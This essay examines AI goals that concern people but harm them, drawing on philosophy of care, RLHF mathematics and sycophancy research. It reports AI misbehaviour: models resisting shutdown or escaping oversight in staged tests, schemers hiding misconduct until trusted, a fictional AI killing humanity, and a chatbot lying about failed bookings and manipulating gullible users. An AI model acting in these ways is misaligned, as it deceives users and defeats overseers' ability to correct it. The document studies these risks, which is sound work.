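# AI goals that are about people but wrong for them, and whether typologies of AI harm can classify them

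## Three ways a misaligned AI could harm people

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend. A system that pursues other aims is misaligned, and much of the writing on AI risk is about what a very capable misaligned system would do to people. Such a system is commonly imagined as either hostile or indifferent to people. In the indifferent case, people die because they stand in the AI's way or because it has another use for the land and air they need. Some imagined AIs are neither hostile nor indifferent. Their goals are about people, such as gaining human approval or increasing human happiness as measured by some instrument, but the version of approval or happiness they pursue would be bad for those people.

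### Goals, means and proxies

Here, an AI has a goal when it steers towards some outcome, adjusting its behavior as circumstances change. A chess program has the goal of winning because its replies tend towards checkmate whatever the opponent plays. It need not feel any desire to win. "Wants" and "seeks" are shorthand for this kind of steering.

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far the shorthand fits language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss interpretationism, the view that a system can have beliefs and desires because of patterns in its overall behavior, whether or not it is conscious or intelligent. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein also consider what the system represents internally and how it is disposed to act. Experts on AI risk disagree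 too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent attributed the harm to human values imprinted on the model and denied that AI has goals of its own. Another was willing to say an AI had a goal even when it was only working through a subtask on a checklist it had written for a job a human gave it, such as moving a database from one language to another.

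That subtask is an instrumental goal, which a system pursues because it leads to something else. A final goal is one it pursues for its own sake. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test of the difference, in which a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, moved through a grid towards a goal square. In one version, a door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key to open it, which it did in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that took it off the best path went towards the key. The key may have distracted the model, or the model may have had a weak tendency to pursue keys for their own sake. Its moves alone are not enough to tell which description is right.

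Arghal and colleagues conclude that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems, and that researchers should examine a model's internal workings as well as its behavior. They give two reasons not to rely on behavior alone. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, so its failure reveals little about its goals. A model with bad goals may also behave well for as long as doing so is useful to it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the problem of ability by testing whether a model uses the capabilities it has toward a given goal, rather than whether it succeeds.

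The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a misaligned system as one that tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. The context matters because a model can serve its user faithfully while working against everyone else.

Such a conflict can arise in at least two ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" for cases where people give a system an imperfect proxy for the goal they had in mind, meaning something measurable that stands in for what they want, as ratings stand in for benefit. In one experiment, human feedback on a model's answers made the model better at convincing evaluators that it was right, but no more accurate. The other way is "goal misgeneralisation", where the training signal is sound but the system learns the wrong goal from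 it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Either process could give a system a goal slightly different from the one its makers wanted, without any ill will in the machine.

### Harm as an aim, as a means and as a by-product

If a powerful AI has a misaligned goal and people suffer as a result, the harm can relate to that goal in three ways.

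*Terminal harm* is harm the AI seeks for its own sake. For example, an AI that wants people to suffer might torture prisoners even though it gains nothing else from it. *Instrumental harm* is harm the AI causes because it helps achieve some other goal. An AI that wants to compute more digits of pi might kill the engineers who are about to switch it off. *Incidental harm* is a by-product of what the AI does and contributes nothing to its goal. The same AI might cover the world's farmland with data centers, causing the people who depended on the crops to starve.

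The three names have no known canonical source, but the distinction behind them is much older than AI. The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham drew a very similar one in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). His example was the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while they were hunting. If Tyrrel killed the king out of hatred, for the pleasure of destroying him, Bentham called the death "ultimately" intentional. If he did it to rob the corpse, the death was "mediately" intentional. If he shot at a stag after seeing that he was as likely to hit the king, it was "obliquely" intentional. If the danger to the king never crossed his mind, it was unintentional. Incidental harm covers the last two cases, because in neither did the king's death serve Tyrrel's purpose.

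In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a test for machines. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage standing if the money had been coming to him anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car was going to be destroyed anyway. In their causal diagrams, an intended outcome must have an arrow leading to it from the agent's decision and another leading from it to the agent's payoff, which is how well the agent does by its own measure. An arrow leads from Bob's decision to Alice's car, but none leads from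 the car to his payoff.

The test counts means as intended, as well as ends. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. It acquires beans, runs the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off, and it intends each of these steps because it would skip any that was certain to happen without it. The simple form of the test fails when an agent acts for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone, as when Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax. The revised test considers the reasons together as a set and requires that no smaller set would do. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, from what she intends.

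The guarantee test separates incidental harm from the other two kinds. For example, the pi-computing AI would build its data centers whether or not the farmers were going to starve anyway. To tell terminal from instrumental harm, we can use Bentham's question and ask whether the prospect of the event would be enough to move the agent if nothing else came of it. It would be enough for the torturer, but the AI that kills its engineers would lose interest in them once nobody could reach the switch.

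These distinctions don't track blame very closely, and an "incidental" harm need not be an accident. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, sets out how criminal law treats the same distinctions. English law counts a means as directly intended even when the end is decent. For example, a court found that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official. Side effects can also count as intended. Someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft for the insurance money, without wanting to kill the passengers but knowing that they will almost certainly die, can still be guilty of murder. Ashton expects algorithms to do more of their harm this way than by aiming at it, since a system focused on one outcome and with little common sense may follow policies that any human would reject.

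There is already some evidence of instrumental harm, but it comes from staged tests. Researchers give a model a goal and some sensitive information, then threaten it with shutdown or leave it a chance to escape oversight. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that models sometimes respond with deceptive or harmful acts when those acts help satisfy the goal, and warns readers not to infer malicious objectives in deployed systems. The tests give no sign of terminal harm. The case for incidental harm on a grand scale rests only on argument. Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI truly indifferent to humanity, and to sentient life generally, would destroy all the life that began on Earth.

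### Three reasons people might die

Published schemes often classify AI disasters by something other than whether the harm was an aim, a means or a by-product. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes a common division by who wanted the bad outcome: misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI did, and accident if those in power did not want it and it happened through error. Taken literally, this division would not count the starving farmers' case as misalignment, because the AI that took their land never wanted them dead. Grace also finds the concepts less helpful when thinking about specific scenarios.

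The closest published match to the terminal, instrumental and incidental split is in Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), a post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Greenblatt supposes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and gives three reasons people might die. Killing many people might help the AIs take over or keep power. The AIs' industrial expansion might make Earth uninhabitable, for instance by boiling the oceans. Or the AIs might actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing, such as altering them drastically without their informed consent.

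Greenblatt estimates the risk from each. With no motive at all to keep people alive, he thinks, AIs with total power would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach. A tiny motive could therefore be enough, whether it came from the AIs' own preferences or from other parties willing to offer the AIs something in return for human survival. Greenblatt puts the chance that such a motive exists at perhaps 85%, and the chance that it exists and suffices at around 70%. After some adjustments, he arrives at about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. If expansion does not cause extinction, he estimates that the takeover itself kills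 about a quarter of people on average, weighting the possible outcomes by their probability, with a 5% chance of extinction. Active motives contribute the least risk, about 8% for mass death and 4% for extinction.

Together, these imply that if AI takes over, the expected death toll is about 50% of the people now living and the chance of extinction is about 25%. Greenblatt presents these figures as rough guesses, calling the post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. In a later comment on the forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised his estimates for industrial expansion to perhaps a 35% chance of killing more than half of humanity and a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction. A reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, while Greenblatt put it at 85%. Because the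 inputs differ so much, the totals deserve little confidence, and the list of reasons is more useful than the numbers.

The list does not match the three kinds of harm exactly. Killing people to take over is plainly instrumental. Deaths from industrial expansion are mostly incidental, but Greenblatt also includes the killing of humans who mildly get in the way, which is instrumental because it removes an obstacle. The active motives are the most mixed. They include wanting people dead and having strong preferences about what people should be like, and a footnote even includes an AI that rewires every brain to approve of the AI. Greenblatt suggests that these motives would have less to do with hatred than with training, where humans are highly salient, so the AI might latch onto some proxy that concerns them. He thinks this is unlikely to matter much, because an AI that reflected on its values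 would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people who happen to be alive.

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018), from a neighboring field, classifies harms differently. It covers risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything that exists today, and sorts them by mechanism. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, as when the suffering of wild animals is repeated across many planets. Agential s-risks arise when an agent wants to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or revenge. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal creates a great deal of suffering that no one seeks for its own sake. The agent may be indifferent to the suffering, or may prefer a painless method but not enough to give up efficiency for it.

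Baumann uses "incidental" more broadly than the three-way split does. He illustrates it with factory farming (though he considers it too small to be an s-risk), where the animals' misery is a by-product of producing cheap meat. But he also includes suffering that is useful for gaining information, such as experiments on sentient creatures, or an advanced AI that runs vast numbers of simulated minds to learn about human psychology. If the experiment works by making its subjects suffer and recording how they react, the suffering is a means. Baumann classes some other harm used as a means as agential, such as threats to bring about the worst possible outcome in order to make an opponent yield. So his scheme has no separate class for instrumental harm. He divides cases by whether anyone set out to cause harm, which may well be the more useful distinction for someone trying to prevent astronomical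 suffering.

Between them, these typologies cover an AI that harms people because it hates them, finds them useful or neglects them. It is less clear where to put an AI that has no wish to hurt anyone, and whose goals are about people but take a form nobody would choose. Such an AI might want people to be happy and keep them in a stupor to make sure of it. It might want them to be safe and so never let them out, or want their approval and not care how it gets it.

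## What makes a goal about people

A human-concerning goal is one whose success depends on the state of people, or of things the AI counts as people. An AI that wants people to praise it has such a goal, but the pi-computing AI does not, even if it needs engineers for now to keep its servers running. Once robots could do the repairs, the state of people would no longer affect whether the AI succeeded.

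The phrase "things the AI counts as people" allows for an AI whose idea of a person differs from ours. For example, if an AI wants people to thank it and learned what gratitude is from recordings of grateful voices, a loudspeaker playing such voices may be enough to satisfy it.

### Hostility, indifference and care

An indifferent AI is easy to distinguish because people are not part of its goal. Hostile and caring AIs are harder to distinguish because both have goals that depend on how people are doing. A hostile AI wants people to be worse off, and a caring one wants what is good for them.

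Suppose an AI keeps a man, Ben, locked in his house. A hostile AI would have a reason to let him out if it discovered that the quiet was doing him good, and an AI that cared about him would have a reason if it discovered that he was miserable. If the AI only wants Ben to be indoors, neither discovery would give it a reason to release him. Its goal is about Ben but does not depend on how well his life is going.

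In *Welfare and Rational Care*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall (2002) argues that when we care for someone, we want his good for its own sake and not as a means to something else, but we also want it for *his* sake. The desire has the person's good as its direct object and the person himself as its indirect object.

Darwall uses John Stuart Mill's explanation of why some people love money to show that someone can want a person to flourish without caring about that person. People first want money for what it buys, and come to associate it so strongly with those things that they want it even when it buys nothing. A wish for someone to flourish could arise in the same way, or on a whim. If a man is in misery, someone who cares about him feels sad on his behalf, while someone who merely wanted him to do well feels disappointed or frustrated. Strong feeling is not enough to show concern for a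 person either. Darwall notes that a man may care intensely about whether his shirts are ironed without caring about anything for its own sake, including the shirts.

Training might produce in a machine something like the love of money Mill described, where a means becomes an end. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025), a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, describes a model that at first flatters people and gathers information as steps towards being a helpful assistant. Reasoning each time about why flattery helps uses computation, so training gradually removes that reasoning, and the model ends up pursuing flattery for its own sake. This is speculation about future systems, but if it can happen with flattery, it could presumably happen with people's health or good mood. The model would then want something good for people, but not for their sake.

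Caring about someone is also different from wanting whatever he wants. In one of Darwall's examples, a depressed man prefers to stay in and sleep, though he knows he would benefit more from going out with friends. He doesn't see why his own good should matter. Someone who cared about him would want him to go out. On Darwall's theory, what is good for a person is what one *should* want for him insofar as one cares about him.

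The "should" means that the facts alone may not settle what is good for someone. Darwall imagines a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. Two people who care about him could agree on everything else, including how pleasant the belief is, and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for him. An AI that could measure contentment perfectly would face the same question.

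The philosopher Connie Rosati has argued that Darwall's theory does not succeed as an analysis of welfare. The theory also looks circular, because caring about someone seems to mean wanting what is good for him. Darwall replies that care is a real psychological state which we can point to without defining it, and he identifies it with a mechanism of sympathy that normal human beings have. That reply is less useful for machines, which may have no such mechanism. But separating care from other goals about people requires only two parts of the theory. One is the distinction between wanting a person's good for his sake and merely wanting him to be in some state. The other is the point that his good may differ from what he thinks it is. Joseph Raz agrees with the second point in his response to Darwall, *Darwall on Rational Care* (2006), where he writes that a life that is good for someone need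 not be the one he thinks is good for him.

### Three tests

We can ask what would satisfy a machine's goal and what the machine would do in situations that may never arise, even though we can't check whether it feels sad on someone's behalf.

The **absence test** is whether a goal could be achieved just as well if there were no people. The pi-computing AI's goal could be, provided that machines could do whatever people now do for it. An AI that wants praise could not achieve its goal at all without people, unless it found something else to praise it. An empty planet would satisfy the goal "No human being is ever in pain", so by this test that goal is not about people, although it sounds as if it is.

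**Could stand-ins satisfy the goal better than existing people?** A stand-in is an altered human, a copy or a human-like creature that satisfies the AI's goal in place of the people who exist now. Suppose an AI tutor's goal is for its pupils to get top marks in spelling, and one of them, Maya, is struggling. Replacing her with a stronger speller would satisfy the goal better, and a class of thirty copies of the best pupil would satisfy it better still. A teacher who cared about Maya would gain nothing from replacing her. Maya herself could become a stand-in if the tutor rewired her brain so that she thought only about spelling.

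**Would the AI change course if it learned that the person, fully informed, objects?** Suppose the AI keeps Ben indoors because it wants him to be safe. Ben knows the accident figures, has thought them over, and still wants to go for a walk. If safety is all the AI wants, his objection gives it a reason to unlock the door only if keeping him inside would endanger him, for instance because he might try to climb out of a window.

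This objection test needs two conditions. First, the judgment must be the person's own. If an AI drugged Ben or wore him down until he agreed to stay in, he would no longer object, but his agreement would not be evidence that the AI cared. The test therefore depends on reflective endorsement, meaning what a person would approve of if informed, unmanipulated and given time to think. Second, ignoring the objection must not otherwise set back the AI's goals. An AI that wants praise will change course at the first complaint simply because complaints mean less praise. A better test is a case where the AI works out that a user would object if she knew what it had done, but that she will never find out. If the AI cared about her, the fact that she would object would still give it a reason to stop.

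Someone can care about a person and still fail the objection test. Darwall contrasts a parent's relation to a toddler with the same parent's relation to a grown child. If the toddler refuses his broccoli, the refusal may matter only as evidence of what is good or bad for him, such as that eating it would upset him. Once the child is a competent adult, his will matters in its own right, and a parent who still considers only his good is being paternalistic. Darwall calls what the adult is owed *respect*, as distinct from care. Even if we are right that a friend's habits are unhealthy, respect can count against pressuring her to change them. So an AI could care about people in Darwall's sense and still treat them all as toddlers. It would also need respect to pass the objection test reliably.

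### Four kinds of distortion

A goal can be about people and still be wrong for them because it tracks the wrong quantity, secures one good at the expense of others, serves the wrong beings, or holds people to a standard they have outgrown. One goal can have several of these faults.

An AI that pursues the wrong quantity has taken a proxy as its goal. A medical chatbot, for example, might seek five-star reviews from its patients instead of better health for them. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a companion to *AI 2027*, describes several goals that training might produce. Training scores an AI's attempts at a task and strengthens whatever earned a high score, so the AI might come to pursue the score itself, or something that merely went along with high scores during training. Kokotajlo is unsure about the first possibility, and writes that it doesn't really happen with people or human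 organizations and that the closest analogy might be drug addicts.

Securing one good without the others is a different problem, because the good may be real and the AI may measure it accurately. Ben is less likely to be hit by a car if he never leaves the house. Kokotajlo explains how training could secure one good without another. Overseers can usually tell whether an AI has finished a task, but they may not be able to tell whether it is being honest, so training could make it helpful without making it honest. The domestication of animals is an older example. In a Gresham College lecture, Jones (2026) describes how the wolves that became dogs traded freedom for security. Nobody forced them; they lingered near campfires for the warmth and scraps. Cats kept more of their independence. Warmth and food are real benefits to dogs, but they don't replace the freedom dogs gave up.

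An AI could avoid both faults and still serve the wrong people. It might want people to have health, freedom, friendship and interesting work, yet let the existing population die out and provide all of these to a new one it had designed. The new people's lives would lack nothing, but the AI would not count the disappearance of the people they replaced as a loss.

A frozen standard may have been right when the AI adopted it. An AI that learned what people want today and enforced it forever would prevent them from changing their minds. If such an AI had learned its standard from the governments of Europe in 1700, it might still be enforcing their views on slavery and on who may vote. The risk is greatest for an AI that follows a written set of rules even where the rules depart from what their writers meant. Kokotajlo compares such rules to legal codes, which are often longer and have had more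 time to mature, yet still need constant rulings as new situations come up. A frozen standard would have no equivalent of the judges who interpret a legal code or the legislature that amends it.

These distortions are possibilities, and AIs may well go wrong in other ways. Kokotajlo questions whether an AI would end up with a slightly wrong version of what its developers intended. If training has failed to give the AI the right goals, it is unclear why it would still think in terms of their intentions at all. It might simply want knowledge and power.

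### Needing people without needing them well

People sometimes hope that an AI that values something humans produce will keep humans around to produce it. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI that values simplicity would love humans, because humans are good at simplifying things. The AI company xAI plans to make an AI that cares about truth and curiosity, on the theory that humans generate truths and inspire curiosity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against this hope in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider an AI that values symmetry, so that the appeal of words like "truth" doesn't distract from the argument.

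An AI's goal of increasing symmetry fails the absence test, because symmetry does not require people. Humans are roughly symmetrical, and they make more symmetrical things, such as car wheels. But the AI could get more symmetry by rearranging the atoms in human bodies and replacing human industry with factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently.

Yudkowsky and Soares then grant the optimist a more favorable assumption, that the AI values some peculiar kind of symmetry and humans are outstanding examples of it. The people alive today would still not be the *most* symmetrical humans possible, so the AI could repeatedly clone the most symmetrical person it found, or engineer better ones. It would also have no reason to let them wander around. Keeping them in a small space with few resources would leave more for making others, so they would probably end up in farms.

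This can happen without any ill will, as it did with hens. Hens are safe from being replaced by machines for now because people have no more efficient way to get eggs. But the people running factory farms mainly cared about the number of eggs, and the cheapest way to get more was to keep hens in very unpleasant conditions. Farmers also bred some birds to lay faster and others to grow more meat, until some modern chickens had breasts so large that they could not walk.

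Even this need for animals may not last. Several startups are trying to make beef without cows. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if people were better at rearranging atoms, there would be far fewer cows.

Some people want more from farms than cheap eggs. They care at least a little about the hens and press farms to treat them better, and some have enough power to make a difference. People disagree about whether an AI would care even slightly about humans in this way. But wanting something from humans, as we want eggs from hens, will not make it care about them, however strong the desire is.

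The hen comparison is imperfect because a farmer wants the egg and would give up the hen for a cheaper source of eggs, whereas the AI in the optimist's version of the example wants the symmetrical humans themselves. Breeders of show dogs are a closer match. They want the dogs themselves, and some of them have bred flat-faced pugs that struggle to breathe. Yudkowsky and Soares write that good treatment would not come from a preference for symmetry or truth, or from any other preference that is not actually about us. But it is not enough for an AI's goal to be about us, since the pug breeder's preference is about pugs and still gives the breeder no reason to want pugs that breathe easily.

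The argument applies most strongly to an AI that has one such preference, wants to satisfy it as much as possible and can easily reshape living things. An AI with several preferences might decide against the farms for some other reason, and a weaker one might have to accept people as they are. In both cases, the preference for symmetry would still give the AI no reason to leave people free.

### Creatures bred to approve

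*AI 2027* contains an example of stand-ins. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of increasingly capable AIs. By late 2027, there is evidence that one of them, Agent-4, is working against its makers. In the "race" ending, one of two, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it anyway because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. That successor and its Chinese counterpart later agree to build a joint system, Consensus-1, which pretends to serve humanity while it expands its factories across the planet.

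In mid-2030, the remaining people are getting in the way of the factories, so Consensus-1 kills almost all of them with biological weapons. By 2035, datacenters and laboratories cover the Earth. Among them are "bioengineered human-like creatures", which are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in office-like surroundings all day, looking at readouts of the AI's progress and excitedly approving of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

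Most of those drives have nothing to do with people. Agent-4 wants to do AI research, to grow in knowledge and influence, and to avoid being shut down. It cares close to nothing about what humans want, much as most people care little about what insects want. *AI 2027* adds in a note that Agent-4 pursued its developers' principles, such as honesty and harmlessness, only as a means to other things. So the approving creatures satisfy only a small part of its goals. *AI 2027* does not explain where that part came from, but training is an obvious candidate. Human overseers had looked at results and approved of them, and Agent-4's predecessor already had a strong bias towards doing things that looked good to them. An AI trained this way might come to value having someone look at its work and be delighted.

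The absence test suggests that this drive is about people, or at least about things that resemble them, because the AI goes to the trouble of making creatures that have no practical use and only watch and approve. The stand-in test shows why the drive did not protect humanity. Creatures bred to approve don't get bored, ask awkward questions or disapprove, as people sometimes do, so the drive gave Consensus-1 no reason to spare billions of potential human admirers. It killed them because they were in the way, not in order to replace them.

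In the ending, robots also scan people's brains as they die and store the copies for future study or revival. *AI 2027* comments in a note, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died," and then repeats, "Arguably." An AI that wanted to preserve humanity and counted a stored scan as a person could regard the whole operation as a success, even though the people would have no lives to lead unless the AI chose to revive them.

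The creatures appear in one sentence of a long, speculative story, and they are not evidence that a real AI would want anything like them. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the literature has reached no consensus on what goals such systems would have, and that they chose one hypothesis to be concrete. The creatures are a useful example because nothing in the story suggests that they are unhappy, and they would praise the AI that made them if asked about it.

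## Seeking approval

The approving creatures in *AI 2027* are fictional, but developers routinely use the kind of training that might lead an AI to want approval. They train chatbots partly by asking people to judge the chatbots' answers, and use these judgments as a proxy for how true and useful the answers are.

### From people's choices to a trained model

A chatbot starts as a *base model*, which has learned to continue text by training on an enormous amount of writing. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers, usually followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

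It begins with comparisons. A rater reads a question and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict them. It gives every answer a score, r. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

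The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 95% if A leads by three. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Only the gap between two scores matters, so no particular score means that an answer is good.

The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human has to read them. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the original model, so training maximizes

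average score − (1/β) × distance from the original model

Here "distance" measures how much the probabilities of the chatbot's answers have changed, and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, in the ideal case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × r).

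Suppose a user is wrong about something, and the original model would agree with him 20% of the time and correct him 80%. If the reward model scores agreeing answers one point higher, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 40%, and β = 3 raises it to 83%. If it scores corrections one point higher, agreement falls to 8% with β = 1 and 1% with β = 3.

### Where approval and benefit come apart

The formula has no term for truth or for how the user fares afterwards. Raters' choices carry some information about both, but they sometimes favor *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their interests.

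Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

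Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also grades the answer. Shapira and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, but a chatbot's thumbs-up button does have users grade the answers to their own questions.

People can also approve of advice that makes them behave worse towards others. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which participants rated a sycophantic model's responses as better than a non-sycophantic model's, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to want to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict they had discussed with it. Its responses were less likely to mention the other person or address that person's point of view.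 Someone deciding whether to apologize is better off having heard the other side, even though making up is not always the right thing to do.

### Saints, sycophants and schemers

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, gave an early description of an AI that wants approval for its own sake. She imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can hold interviews and work trials but cannot check references. Some candidates are Saints, who want what is good for the child in the long run. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy now or satisfies the letter of the child's instructions. The rest are Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes and will behave well until they have it. All three types could pass any test an eight-year-old is likely to invent.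 The child represents human developers, and the hiring process represents training, which selects models by their outward behavior.

Cotra's Sycophant can do much more than flatter people to win their approval. A financial adviser that wants its customers' approval might put their money into a Ponzi scheme, because the returns look wonderful for a while. A biotechnology model that wins approval by developing vaccines quickly might secretly release pathogens it already understands. If people found out and punished such behavior, further training might turn the model into a Saint, or it might teach the model to hide the behavior.

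Of the two dangerous types, only the Sycophant must have a goal about people. Cotra's example Schemer wants to understand physics and chemistry, and it pleases people only while they can still retrain it. A Sycophant always needs people to be pleased. According to Cotra, optimists about alignment hope to use this need by rewarding Sycophants for reporting other models' misbehavior. Pessimists expect most models to be Schemers, which would not care about the reward. Some optimists also doubt that advanced models will have long-term goals, and find the three types too anthropomorphic.

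### Sycophancy in 2023 and 2026

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to have written it. When users questioned a correct answer, the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants frequently accepted the error, although they could name the right poet if asked.

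The researchers then looked for the cause in 15,000 human comparisons of the kind that developers use to train reward models. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though people also favored truthful answers. The reward model for Claude 2 similarly favored both qualities. When a user held a misconception, it scored a persuasive sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

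Training on approval explains only part of the sycophancy, though. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and optimizing against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

Much newer models are still sycophantic. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight of them in conversations where a simulated user insisted, appealed to personal experience or steered towards a preferred answer. Grok 4.6 failed in 26.2% of the sycophancy scenarios, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. The most common failure was dropping a sound position when the user pressed without giving a new reason. Of the failures, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favored the harder ones, so rates in everyday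 use are probably lower.

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) found a lower rate in real use. It covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, twice the rate when they did not. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems that included this kind of pressure. In a test on relationship guidance, the new model was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, though other changes between the two models may also have helped.

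### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

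The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), explains the training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals at once, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode does not show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

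OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the new model, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

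The release reached everyone on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

People probably did like the model, as the user trial indicated, but it was a mistake to treat this as evidence that the model was good for them. In its first account, OpenAI said it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should catch flattery that people tire of, but it would miss bad advice that they remain happy with.

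### Training on feedback from users

OpenAI mixed user ratings with other signals. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when user feedback is the only signal. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained it towards answers that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

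Within a few rounds, the model learned to do harmful things that pleased these users. In conversations like those with a therapist, it encouraged people who said they wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, it claimed the booking had gone through, because users could not see the error and disliked hearing about one. It nudged undecided people into bad choices, such as trying cigarettes, and agreed with users' political views even when they were extreme. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned to behave harmfully.

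In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. Real populations are more varied, so in the therapy setting the researchers made most users independent-minded people who gave sensible feedback. The others were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and approved when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their worst plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice, because this earned the most approval from both groups. The result also held when the descriptions did not reveal that the susceptible users were gullible.

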